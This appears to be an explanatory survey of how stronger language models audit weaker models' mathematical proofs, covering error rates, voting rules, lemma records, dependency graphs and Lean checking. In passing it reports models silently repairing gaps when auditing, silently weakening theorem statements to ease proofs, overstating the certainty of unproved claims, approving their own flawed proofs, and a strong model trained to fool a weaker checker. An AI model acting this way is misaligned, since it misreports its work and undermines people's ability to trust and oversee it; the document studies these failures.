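# Stronger models as auditors of weaker models' mathematics: finding errors, correcting them, and how far to trust the checker

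## What it means for a stronger model to check a weaker model's mathematics

Language models now write proofs in research mathematics, and other language models check them. These two jobs can go to models of unequal strength. The weaker model, the searcher, may be a small model, or a larger one with a short budget or a restricted set of moves. It often hands over only partial results, such as lemmas (smaller statements used to prove the main one), single cases, constructions, or proofs with gaps. The auditor, normally the stronger model, then decides which of these results the rest of the work can build on.

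An auditor may only have to judge a proof valid or invalid, but some tasks require more. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that write and check proofs, the checker must list specific errors and give the number of the first step that fails, or −1 if every step holds. If the task allows it, an auditor may also return a corrected or shorter proof.

### A lemma about 12

Suppose the weaker model produces the lemma that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n. Its proof has three steps. Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide n². Therefore 3 and 4 also divide n. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product, 12, divides n.

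The first and last steps are fine. The auditor objects to the middle one, which relies on the rule that whatever divides n² also divides n. That rule holds for primes, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and so the conclusion about 3 stands. But 4 is not prime. It can take one factor of 2 from each copy of n, so all that follows is that n is even. The auditor then gives n = 6 as a counterexample: 6² = 36 = 12 × 3, and 12 does not divide 6. (The argument does prove that 6 divides n, a weaker lemma that an auditor might offer as a repair.)

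The objection about 4 shows that the proof fails, but the number 6 shows that the lemma itself is false, which anyone can confirm without trusting the auditor. A proof can also fail when its lemma is true. For example, it is true that if 36 divides n², then 6 divides n. A proof could use the same bad rule to argue that since 4 and 9 divide n², they also divide n, so 36 divides n, and therefore 6 does. An auditor that only tested the lemma on examples would find no counterexample and would miss the false step.

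An auditor that knows why a lemma is true might supply the right argument in its own reasoning and pass the proof without reporting the gap, a failure known as silent repair. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe a case in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification for an olympiad proof that left out cases, then accepted the proof. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test of language models on randomly sampled conjectures, forbids silent repair in its instructions for proof review. The auditor must treat the derivation as untrusted, check that every outside theorem applies, and look for circular reasoning and missing cases. It may fill in routine details only if it reports doing so.

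### Why divide the work

Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so it helps if each attempt is cheap. Some of the clearest figures on cost come from work in Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Acceptance shows that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

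*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean. A frontier model (one of the most capable available), by default Claude Opus, directs the work, while inexpensive models search for proofs, up to eight at a time with one statement each. Reviewer agents look for counterexamples and mark each statement "ready" or "needing revision", and another agent shortens finished proofs. Proof search accounted for most of the cost, so the team compared seven models on 52 lemmas. Every model solved at least 45, but the price per solved lemma ranged from about 4 cents to 53 cents. The lemmas were too easy to rank the models, so the comparison is little evidence of how they would do on hard research problems, but it gives little reason to pay the top price for routine lemmas.

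*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a larger saving in absolute terms, on proofs about computer programs. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the study, tried 1,325 theorems first, and Claude Opus took over where Luna failed. The recorded cost was $643, 64% less than the $1,792 for Opus alone, though the $643 is somewhat understated because some Luna sessions left no usage record. All of the saving came from theorems that Luna settled by itself. The others cost about 9% more than they would have with Opus alone, because Luna's failed attempts added to the cost. Opus was finishing proofs and Lean was checking them, so the result is evidence for using a cheaper model to search for proofs, not for the value of a stronger model as an auditor.

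Partial results also give later attempts a better place to start. In the competition-mathematics pipeline of *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), lemmas that pass an independent check go into a shared memory, which the next round of solvers receives. One solver starts without this memory, in case the others are all stuck on the same bad idea.

Having a stronger model check a weaker model's mathematics isn't worthwhile if checking a result takes as much work as producing it. The case for doing so therefore relies on an old intuition that checking is easier than finding. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a completed sudoku, which takes moments to check. Similarly, factoring 8,051 into two primes takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

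Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. A more extreme case comes from computer science, where it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The best-known theory on the subject cannot show that checking is easy in general, because it concerns NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are quick to check.

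Proofs in ordinary prose are somewhere in between. Authors leave out steps that a checker has to rebuild, so checking a proof involves some of the work of finding one. A checker must also verify every step to accept a proof, but needs only one bad step to reject it. This is why an auditor's objection is often much easier to check than the proof itself, as n = 6 was.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) directly compares solving with checking on difficult, open-ended problems. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and human annotators marked both. Except on a few problems, the share of steps each model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step without reading it would be right on exactly the steps that were correct, so its score as a checker would equal its score as a solver. The higher checking scores therefore show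 that the models could tell some good steps from bad ones, but not that checking was easy for them.

### Counting the auditor's mistakes

An auditor can err by accepting a flawed proof (a false acceptance) or rejecting a valid one (a false rejection). Suppose a searcher submits 200 proofs, of which 40 are valid.

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 36 | 4 (false rejections) | 40 |
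| Flawed proofs | 24 (false acceptances) | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The false rejection rate is 4/40, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 24/160, or 15%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, which here is (90% + 85%) / 2 = 87.5%. An auditor can't score well on this measure just by favoring the more common answer. One that rejected every proof would judge 160 of these 200 correctly, for an ordinary accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than random guessing.

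An auditor with a respectable score can still accept many flawed proofs. Of the 60 proofs the auditor accepted, 24 (40%) are flawed, because the base rate, the share of proofs that were valid before any audit, is low.

Self-consistency is how often an auditor gives the same verdict on the same proof. Naik and colleagues measured it by asking a model each question three times and counting the proofs on which all three verdicts agreed. A consistent auditor can still be wrong, since one that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent. But consistency affects how much it helps to ask the same auditor again. Suppose two auditors each accept 15% of flawed proofs. If the first accepts the same flawed proofs every time, asking it again changes nothing. If the second has an independent 15% chance of accepting any flawed proof each time, its three verdicts on a flawed proof will agree only about 62%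 of the time (0.85³ + 0.15³), so repeated questioning will expose many of its mistakes.

Research papers use the term "false negative" with opposite meanings. For Naik and colleagues, it means accepting a flawed proof, because they are trying to detect errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it to mean rejecting a correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention. The models that Naik and colleagues tested on olympiad-level proofs had average balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7%.

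### From ranked answers to audited proofs

The first checkers of this kind ranked solutions to school math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had one model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second, the verifier, to estimate the chance that each was correct. The system then returned the solution with the highest score. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model 30 times larger.

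The team also found that a large generator with a small verifier, the reverse of the arrangement described above, did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that their verifiers relied on rough cues and did little real checking, so the result may not apply to auditors that reason through a proof. With their smaller model, results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, because more candidates make it more likely that at least one is wrong in a way the verifier misses. A searcher that makes thousands of attempts that each take little compute runs the same risk.

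Those verifiers learned from final answers alone, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) checked individual steps instead. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and trained a model to estimate the probability that each step was right. They scored a whole solution by multiplying those probabilities, so twenty steps at 98% each give a score of only 67%. Choosing solutions by this score solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, which was more than a verifier trained on final answers achieved. In some experiments, their large step-checking model replaced the human labellers and marked the solutions of much smaller models, an early case of a stronger model judging a weaker model's mathematics line by line.

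Researchers can compare a final answer with a key, but a proof has no such key because the reasoning itself is in question. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) lists the faults that make written proofs hard to check: models assume what they are meant to prove, test a few small cases and call it a proof, add convenient assumptions, or cite plausible theorems that do not exist. By 2026, auditors were checking research papers. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests each proposal, found a mistake in a number-theory manuscript when running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, working without OSVerify, had found nothing in 12 rounds. Liu presents this as a selected success of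 systems from Liu's own group, so it doesn't show how often such audits succeed. But it does suggest that an auditor's strength depends on its procedure as well as its model.

### The easier direction of oversight

AI safety researchers worry mostly about the opposite arrangement, in which a weaker system has to supervise a stronger one, which they call scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) estimated how often this would succeed in four non-mathematical games when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for a debating game and between 9% and 14% for the other three, and it fell further as the gap grew.

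In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers rewarded a strong model for getting a much weaker checker to accept wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The strong model did this easily at first. The checker caught up only after several rounds of training on the solutions that had fooled it, and that training required the correct answers.

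A stronger model has an advantage when it audits a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues found that, on problems with definite answers, weak models make errors that are easier to detect than those of strong models. A stronger model's success at checking a weaker one is therefore poor evidence that a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. An auditor that reliably catches a small model's errors may also still miss the subtler errors of a model as capable as itself.

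No stronger model is available to check the strongest model's mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, about half of them unverified at the time, according to Liu. Within days, three papers had been removed from the collection because of a sign error, and fourteen more had needed revision. OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, later found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. A good procedure can evidently find errors in a leading model's work, but finding some errors does not certify that none are left.

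Using several reviewers does not settle whether a proof is correct either. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper in algebra, received several independent AI reviews, all of which missed gaps in two of its arguments. The gaps were found when GPT-5.6 Sol began to rewrite the paper in Lean.

Lean can check proofs from the strongest models without a stronger model. In November 2026, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in the form of a Lean formalization of reportedly 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 of its modules compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. A kernel can check a proof of this size without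 being able to find one, because the proof spells out every step.

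## What the search passes to the auditor, and how errors travel

A searcher often runs out of budget before it solves its problem, so much of what reaches the auditor is unfinished. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave two inexpensive models five attempts at each theorem, then up to ten rounds of six more attempts, with a limit of ten minutes per theorem. Other systems limit what a model can see. In *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), each agent receives only the files its task needs, without the conversation that produced them.

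Such a search may produce a lemma, a single case, a failed attempt, or a conditional claim (the theorem holds if some other statement does). *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for long proofs. When handing over its section, each solver must state exactly what the section proves, list the claims it relies on and anything still unproved, and mark the section solved, partial or blocked.

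Failed attempts are worth passing on if the record shows what failed. Lin and colleagues keep a shared directory of abandoned approaches, recording where each one broke down and under what conditions a variant might still work. Under their instructions, a program that fails to run counts as missing evidence, not as a counterexample. The system in *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), built to attack an open problem, did not make this distinction. It accepted a proof only if three models all approved it, and it counted a technical failure as a rejection. In 10 of 12 verification rounds, at least one model returned an error or an unreadable answer, so the system could not have accepted any proof in those rounds.

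### What must travel with a lemma

Suppose a searcher proves that if a prime p divides n², then p divides n, and the auditor correctly accepts the proof. But the summary that goes to the next worker omits the word "prime" and reads "whatever divides n² divides n". That worker applies the rule to 12 and obtains the earlier false lemma, that 12 divides n whenever it divides n². An auditor that checks the second proof and takes the rule as established will find the deduction correct, so neither audit catches the error introduced in the summary.

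A record like the following would have prevented it.

| What travels | In this example |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | If p divides n², then p divides n |
| Assumptions | p is prime and n is a positive whole number |
| Notation | "p divides n" means that n = pk for some whole number k |
| Depends on | A prime that divides a product divides one of its factors |
| Status | Proved, and accepted by the auditor |

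Several systems use records of this kind. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), every proposed lemma has a description, a list of the lemmas it should depend on, a list of the results that will use it, and the label "proved: false" until a proof exists. *EULER* (2026) adds version numbers. If anyone changes a statement, the system creates a new version and leaves the existing evidence attached to the old version.

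Versions matter because models change statements. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that a language model silently altered statements to make them easier to prove. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), an account of proofs about memory-management software, similarly warns of a model adding assumptions until the proof becomes easy. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts the altered lemma because its proof is valid, but a later step that needs the original lemma will fail to compile. Ordinary prose has no such check, so the mismatch can go unnoticed.

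The status label needs more than two values. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, describes two months of work in which Claude produced the proofs and code while Padhi ran the computations and enforced the checks. The paper labels a claim "proved" if it has a complete argument, "machine-verified" if exact computation confirms it over a stated range, and "supported" if it rests only on a pattern in data. Claude had reported all three kinds of claim with equal confidence. In one case, a count from the game of Chomp ran 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, but the next value was 12 rather than the 11 that the pattern suggested.

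A claim's status is also easy to lose. The system that Xu and colleagues studied never approved a proof, so every review was a refutation, but it collected lemmas from the reviews as well as from the proofs. Of the 93 lemmas in its library, 24 came from rejected arguments, with the objections stripped out. A rejected argument can contain true lemmas, but later agents could not tell which claims the reviewer had disputed.

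### Extracting lemmas from stalled proofs

The pipeline in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* has a separate step for identifying a missing lemma when the searcher can't. The "well" is when a solver revises a wrong proof until its grader, usually the same model, grades it as basically correct. When attempts stall, a conjecture extractor reads the best ones and writes a new proof that would be complete if a few clearly stated conjectures were true, aiming to use as few as possible.

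The extractor must word each conjecture so that someone who has never seen the original problem can understand it. It also writes out the negation in full, because a different solver receives it. For a problem about fractional parts, one conjecture was that for every α between 0 and 1, there is an odd n that does not divide ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Its negation is that for some α between 0 and 1, every odd n divides that sum. One fresh solver tries to prove the conjecture and another the negation. The pipeline stores a result only if the grader passes exactly one of the two proofs. Otherwise, it records the conjecture as ambiguous.

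With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, the full pipeline scored 55% on 30 olympiad-style problems. Without the conjecture step it scored 34.3%, even with a budget of up to about 2.1 million tokens (word fragments) per problem. The team's repeated trials with a cheaper model imply a spread of about 5 points between runs, much smaller than this gap. The conjecture step as a whole therefore seems to help, but this comparison can't show which part of it is responsible.

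The team's explanation is that a plausible but flawed proof misleads a model that judges lemmas taken from it. To test this, they gave Gemini 3 Flash 73 extracted conjectures. When it saw each one alone, it settled 30, meaning that the grader accepted its proof of the conjecture or its negation. When it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts, it settled 25. The team stresses that the model failed to settle 20 of the original 30 when given the added context. But it must also have settled 15 that it had failed to settle alone, since only 10 of its 25 successes were among the original 30. Chance could easily produce 20 losses and 15 gains, so the test is weak evidence that context does harm.

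An auditor that judges a lemma alone may not know what a symbol means or which assumptions hold throughout the proof. It also can't tell whether the lemma, even if true, is strong enough for the step that needs it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) partly addresses this by instructing the checker to name any missing lemma or definition in full. The checker must also confirm that each cited result uses the same definitions as the proof and that all of its assumptions hold there. Cao and colleagues have one agent set the notation and assumptions for all the others.

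### Dependency graphs

Unlike a list of lemmas, a dependency graph shows which ones a proof needs, by drawing an arrow from each result to those that use it. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph from a written proof before translating the proof into Lean. A model divides the proof into conditions, definitions, lemmas and conclusions. Each item has its original wording, a list of the items it depends on, and a self-contained restatement. The system then checks that no item depends on a later one or, through a loop, on itself, and that every item except the conclusions supports another.

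When the system tries to prove a lemma, it may use only the items on that lemma's list. If it fails, it tries to prove the negation. A proof of the negation means the original statement was wrong or imprecise. If both attempts fail, the system attributes the failure to the prover and leaves the statement undecided.

Restricting the prover in this way stops it from taking shortcuts. In one of the test proofs, the third lemma followed from the second. When the prover could use everything that came earlier, it derived the third lemma from the first without using the second. That is fine if the goal is any valid proof of the theorem, but it leaves the original step from the second lemma to the third unchecked. *FaithSieve* (2026) notes that proving that a implies c does not show that a implies b or that b implies c. Similarly, a strong prover could directly prove the earlier claim that if 36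 divides n², then 6 divides n, without checking the false step in the searcher's proof.

On 184 undergraduate theorems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 with enforced dependencies and 0.417 without them. A step counts toward the score only if it compiles, keeps its original meaning and uses the right dependencies. Enforcement guarantees the right dependencies, so part of the gap is built into the measure. But the share of steps that the system completed without error also rose, from 42.8% to 53.3%. The theorems came with curated proofs, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles the flawed output of a weak searcher.

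A graph also limits the damage when an accepted lemma turns out to be false. The system in *Danus* (2026) stores each checked statement with its proof and links it to the statements the proof uses. If a statement is later found to be false, the system removes it along with everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. One of its graphs held 3,157 statements and 8,616 links, too many for anyone to trace from memory.

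### Reusing partial proofs

Lean makes it easier to hand over an unfinished proof because it reports the line where an attempt fails and the goal that remains there. VERITAS keeps the steps before that line once Lean has confirmed them, and starts new attempts from that point. The model also receives Lean's error messages and the continuations that have already failed there.

One theorem is that a whole number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried to prove it by contradiction, assuming n = x² = t³ with n below 64. It showed that x is less than 8 and then claimed that t is less than 4, which would leave only a few cases to check. All five attempts failed at the claim about t because the automatic method they called could not prove it. VERITAS kept the earlier steps, and the next round supplied the missing argument that if t were 4 or more, t³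 would be at least 64.

A partial proof of this kind shows that the theorem follows from the remaining goal, which is written out. Lean can accept the first steps even if that goal is false.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on 244 competition theorems:

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the first five attempts | 175 | 149 |
| Solved after the further search | 212 | 202 |
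| Added by the search | 37 | 53 |
| Added proofs that continued from a partial proof | 16 | 23 |

When the team removed the stored partial proofs and always started from the beginning, the totals hardly changed, at 210 and 204, although the last row makes reuse look essential. The models found other routes to most of the same theorems. Reuse mainly saved money, about 10% of the cost of the search. No stronger model took part, since each small model filled every language-model role in its own run and Lean did the checking.

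### How correct parts make a wrong proof

A proof can be wrong even when all its parts are correct, most simply because a case is missing. A searcher might prove a claim for numbers that leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, but not for those that leave remainder 2. Both proofs would pass review, and the gap might go unnoticed. The system in *Turing Agent* (2026) guards against this by accepting a split of a problem into parts only after Lean confirms that the parts together imply the whole.

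Definitions can also change between sections. If one section counts 0 as a natural number and another does not, a lemma from the first may fail in the second at 0. A proof can also look complete because each part is right, even though nobody has shown that the parts fit together. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a model that had to smooth a surface with corners. It correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, but it never checked that the adjustments agreed where neighboring regions overlapped.

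A grader can also accept a conditional claim as proved, even when the solution says what is missing. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* examines a solution from another olympiad pipeline. The solution gave two partial results, reduced the problem to a statement it could not prove, and said that it was incomplete. That pipeline's grader accepted it in 6 of 20 trials, but in none after the researchers deleted the admission. They concluded that the admission had led the grader to check whether the partial results were true instead of whether the problem was solved.

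Lin and colleagues try to prevent these failures with two levels of review. First, a local reviewer compares each section with its assigned task and with the sections it depends on. The reviewer marks a section "ready" if later sections may rely on it, "conditional" if it makes progress but leaves something open, and "rejected" if it proves the wrong thing or relies on a false step. A section with any acknowledged gap cannot be marked "ready". If a section fails, the system retries only that section and keeps the other finished work.

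A global reviewer then reads the entire assembled proof alongside the original problem. It receives the local reviews, with a warning that a "ready" verdict is not a proof. It looks for changed definitions, missing cases, lemmas used under the wrong assumptions, and conditional claims later treated as established. When one section misuses a result from another, the reviewer names both sections. Several global reviews run independently, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it.

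On 300 research-level theorems from computer science, the whole system scored 54.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 30.3% for the same model answering directly. The system also used far more computation and explored several strategies before writing, so we can't attribute the gain to the reviews alone.

### How errors accumulate

Even if the parts fit together perfectly, small error rates add up. Suppose each accepted lemma is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that n lemmas are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ, an expression that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for the steps of a single solution. The chance that a proof resting on all n lemmas is unsound is therefore

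1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.02, this is about 33% with n = 20 lemmas and about 64% with 50. Cutting e to 0.005 would lower the figure for 20 lemmas to about 10%. n must include the lemmas that the proof uses indirectly, and there can be many of them. The longest chains in the Danus graph were 54 levels deep.

The e in this formula is the share of accepted lemmas that are wrong, not the auditor's false acceptance rate. In the earlier example of 200 proofs, the false acceptance rate was 15% but e was 40%, so a proof that rested on three of the accepted results would have about a 78% chance of being unsound. Estimating e for a real auditor requires proofs whose faults are already known.

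Making the auditor stricter lowers e, but false rejections also compound across steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of valid steps will pass a valid 60-step proof 94% of the time. At 1% per step, it would pass the proof only about 55% of the time. This is a reason to give the auditor short lemmas, since a mistaken rejection then discards one lemma instead of the whole proof.

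The independence assumption is rarely true. If every lemma relies on the same misread definition, they may all be wrong. With e = 0.02, the chance that a 20-lemma proof is unsound can be anywhere from 2%, if the lemmas are either all right or all wrong, to 40%, if no two errors ever occur together. Shared errors make failure less frequent for a given e, but each failure does more damage, as when a single sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts.

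An auditor that tends to overlook the same kinds of errors as the searcher will also miss them repeatedly. Lin and colleagues ran their system with two models that had nearly equal success rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and then chose one proof for each problem. The final score was 64.7% when Pro's own verifier decided whether to keep Pro's proof, and 71.0% when Flash reviewed it. The review procedures differed as well as the models, but the result is consistent with different models noticing different mistakes.

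Errors also affect the work that follows them. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) found that the first error tended to come earlier in model-written proofs with lower scores. Supplying relevant lemmas moved the average first error from 24% to 30% of the way through the proof. The link between early errors and low scores is consistent with early mistakes spoiling later steps, though weaker reasoning could cause both.

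The search may make the lemmas in a finished proof less reliable than accepted lemmas in general. A false lemma is often more useful than a true one because it can imply things that aren't true, including whatever the proof needs. A searcher that tries many lemmas and keeps those that complete the proof will therefore tend to select false ones that the auditor missed. The formula also assumes that the lemmas fit together, so it doesn't account for missing cases or mismatched assumptions.

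### What a late check costs

In Padhi's account of the five combinatorics problems, a sign error in an equation for an exponential factor led to two days of subtly wrong output. Padhi found it only after noticing that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term. In another calculation, a badly computed limit corrupted a sequence from about the 104th term onward. The early terms were correct, so a test on small cases would have passed. The error became apparent when a recurrence failed to fit the full sequence.

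In a third episode, an early check took only a twenty-line script. Claude had reduced one problem to another in five steps, each checked only against the one before it. The script compared the output of the whole chain with seven values, five from independent methods and two that had played no part in building the chain. All seven agreed. This tested the connections between the steps as well as the steps themselves, although seven matching values do not prove a general formula.

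According to Padhi, comparison with an independently known quantity caught every error in the project's record, and reading the work caught none. Padhi's only mathematical training was a university course in multivariable calculus, so an expert reader, or a stronger model acting as auditor, might have caught some errors sooner. The most damaging episodes were those in which Padhi had put off a check. By the time a contradiction appeared, it was far from the mistake that caused it, and other results already depended on that mistake.

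## How an auditor looks for errors in a proof

In the simplest audit, the auditor reads the problem and the whole proof once and returns "valid" or "invalid", usually with reasons. The main weakness of this method is that one reading often misses an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared auditors of different strengths on three collections of proofs. Strong and weak models accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs but rejected very different shares of flawed ones.

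More elaborate procedures are meant to catch more errors by asking the auditor again, dividing the proof into parts, or separating the step that looks for errors from the step that judges them. Each of these also creates new ways to reject a valid proof.

### Asking more than once

Suppose an auditor checks each proof five times, independently. On each check, it has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of objecting to a valid one. The shares of flawed and valid proofs it rejects depend on how many objections are required for rejection.

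| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | 30% | 5% |
| One objection in five | 83% | 23% |
| Two objections in five | 47% | 2% |
| Three objections in five (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

Taking a majority vote over several readings makes this auditor worse at catching errors, because the vote ignores any flaw that only a minority of readings find. Pessimistic voting, which rejects a proof after a single objection, catches most flawed proofs but also rejects almost a quarter of the valid ones. Requiring two objections catches more flawed proofs than a single verdict does and rejects fewer valid ones.

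Huang and colleagues tested both voting rules on 300 olympiad solutions. Collecting more verdicts barely changed the results under majority voting but kept improving them under pessimistic voting. Majority voting may have had so little effect because some flaws are easier to see than others. As verdicts are added, a majority vote becomes almost certain to reject proofs whose flaws most readings catch, and almost certain to accept proofs whose flaws most readings miss. These two changes can cancel out.

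If the auditor misses an error in every reading, no voting rule will reveal it. This is one reason to vary the instructions between readings, as prompt ensembles do.

### Checking smaller pieces

A fifth reading of a long proof may be as superficial as the first, so Huang and colleagues also told the auditor to concentrate on a few lines at a time. Checking this closely wastes effort on proofs with obvious errors, so their most efficient version starts with the whole proof. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, it checks each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it objects to something. With three levels, it makes at most seven checks (1 + 2 + 4).

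They tested this with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded. The share of flawed solutions rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of valid ones accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Some of those lost solutions were in fact invalid. The team read 20 solutions that GPT-5 had rejected and the graders had passed. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine of them, and minor slips in another nine. Its other two objections were nonsense. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave nonsensical objections in 18 of 20 such cases. Rejecting a solution on a single objection is therefore much safer with a strong auditor than with a weak one.

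The team was judging its own method, but others have found similar mistakes in expert labels. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the solutions in Hard2Verify, the set of difficult problems. Of 42 solutions counted as valid, five contained a false step or lacked a necessary part of the argument.

Better checking can also improve the proofs, if the model that wrote them uses the objections to revise them. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 13 points out of 42 with no checking, 17 when it read each whole proof 12 times, and 22 when it checked progressively smaller pieces. Checking smaller pieces also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. With only six problems, the ranking of the two methods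 could easily change in another trial.

### Writing out every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) requires the auditor to write out each step in greater detail, following the original reasoning, and to record what the step relies on. The auditor separates these dependencies into statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine background. For each outside result, the auditor must have a proof or an exact source and check that the result applies.

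Every step of the proof begins as "open". It becomes "verified" once the auditor has justified everything in it, and "flawed" only if the auditor can point to something definite, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. The auditor then rechecks each supposed flaw, in case it is only an unfamiliar convention. It accepts the proof if every step is verified, and rejects it if a recheck confirms a flaw or if five rounds in a row bring no progress. The instructions also forbid the auditor to verify a step by substituting a different argument, which guards against it fixing an error without reporting it.

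Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof, a collection of problems that mathematicians had met in their own unpublished research. AI systems had written the proofs, and GPT-5.4 was the auditor. These are averages over three trials:

| Procedure | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Sentence by sentence, without the records | 9 | 9 |
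| Full step-by-step procedure | 8 | 10 |

The full procedure caught every flawed proof, one more than the simpler sentence-by-sentence reading. But it also wrongly rejected one more valid proof, so the two methods classified the same number correctly. With so few proofs, we can conclude little about whether the detailed records are worth the extra work.

The three valid proofs the auditor rejected depended on unstated conventions. In two of them, it objected that a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. The stated definition allows zeros, but specialists normally assume there are none. A stricter auditor will make more objections of this kind, and a referee may still want the author to add the missing assumption.

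Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly in a single reading when asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps instead of being asked whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned about these problems from public discussions, so the result may not show that a well-worded request can replace the whole procedure. Sun discarded other auditors' runs if their logs mentioned such material, but a log may not show what a model remembers from training.

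### Rewriting the proof into blocks

A proof step is hard to check if the assumptions behind it are scattered over several pages. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model therefore rewrites the proof before checking it. The new version is in ordinary language and is divided into blocks, each containing its premises, one conclusion, a proof of that conclusion, and references to any other blocks it uses. Assumptions that hold throughout a section, such as "let S be a vector space", carry over to the blocks inside it.

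The auditor then receives one block at a time. It takes the conclusions of the other blocks as given, provided that their conditions hold. Because the blocks stay short, a longer proof requires more checks without making each one longer. This helps because models tend to do worse as their input grows. A model called the calibrator then collects the objections, drops those too trivial for the chosen standard, and locates the rest in the original proof. The system can repeat this process several times and keep every error found in any run.

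One of the test proofs, for an olympiad problem, correctly showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as though all nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The two statements were far apart in the original. The rewritten block put the earlier result next to the argument that used it, and the auditor found the mismatch between them.

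With GPT-5.4 mini as the auditor, the team compared the block method with direct reading on the Hard2Verify solutions, which stronger models had written. After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The team collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. The block method found more of these errors than direct reading, but still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.

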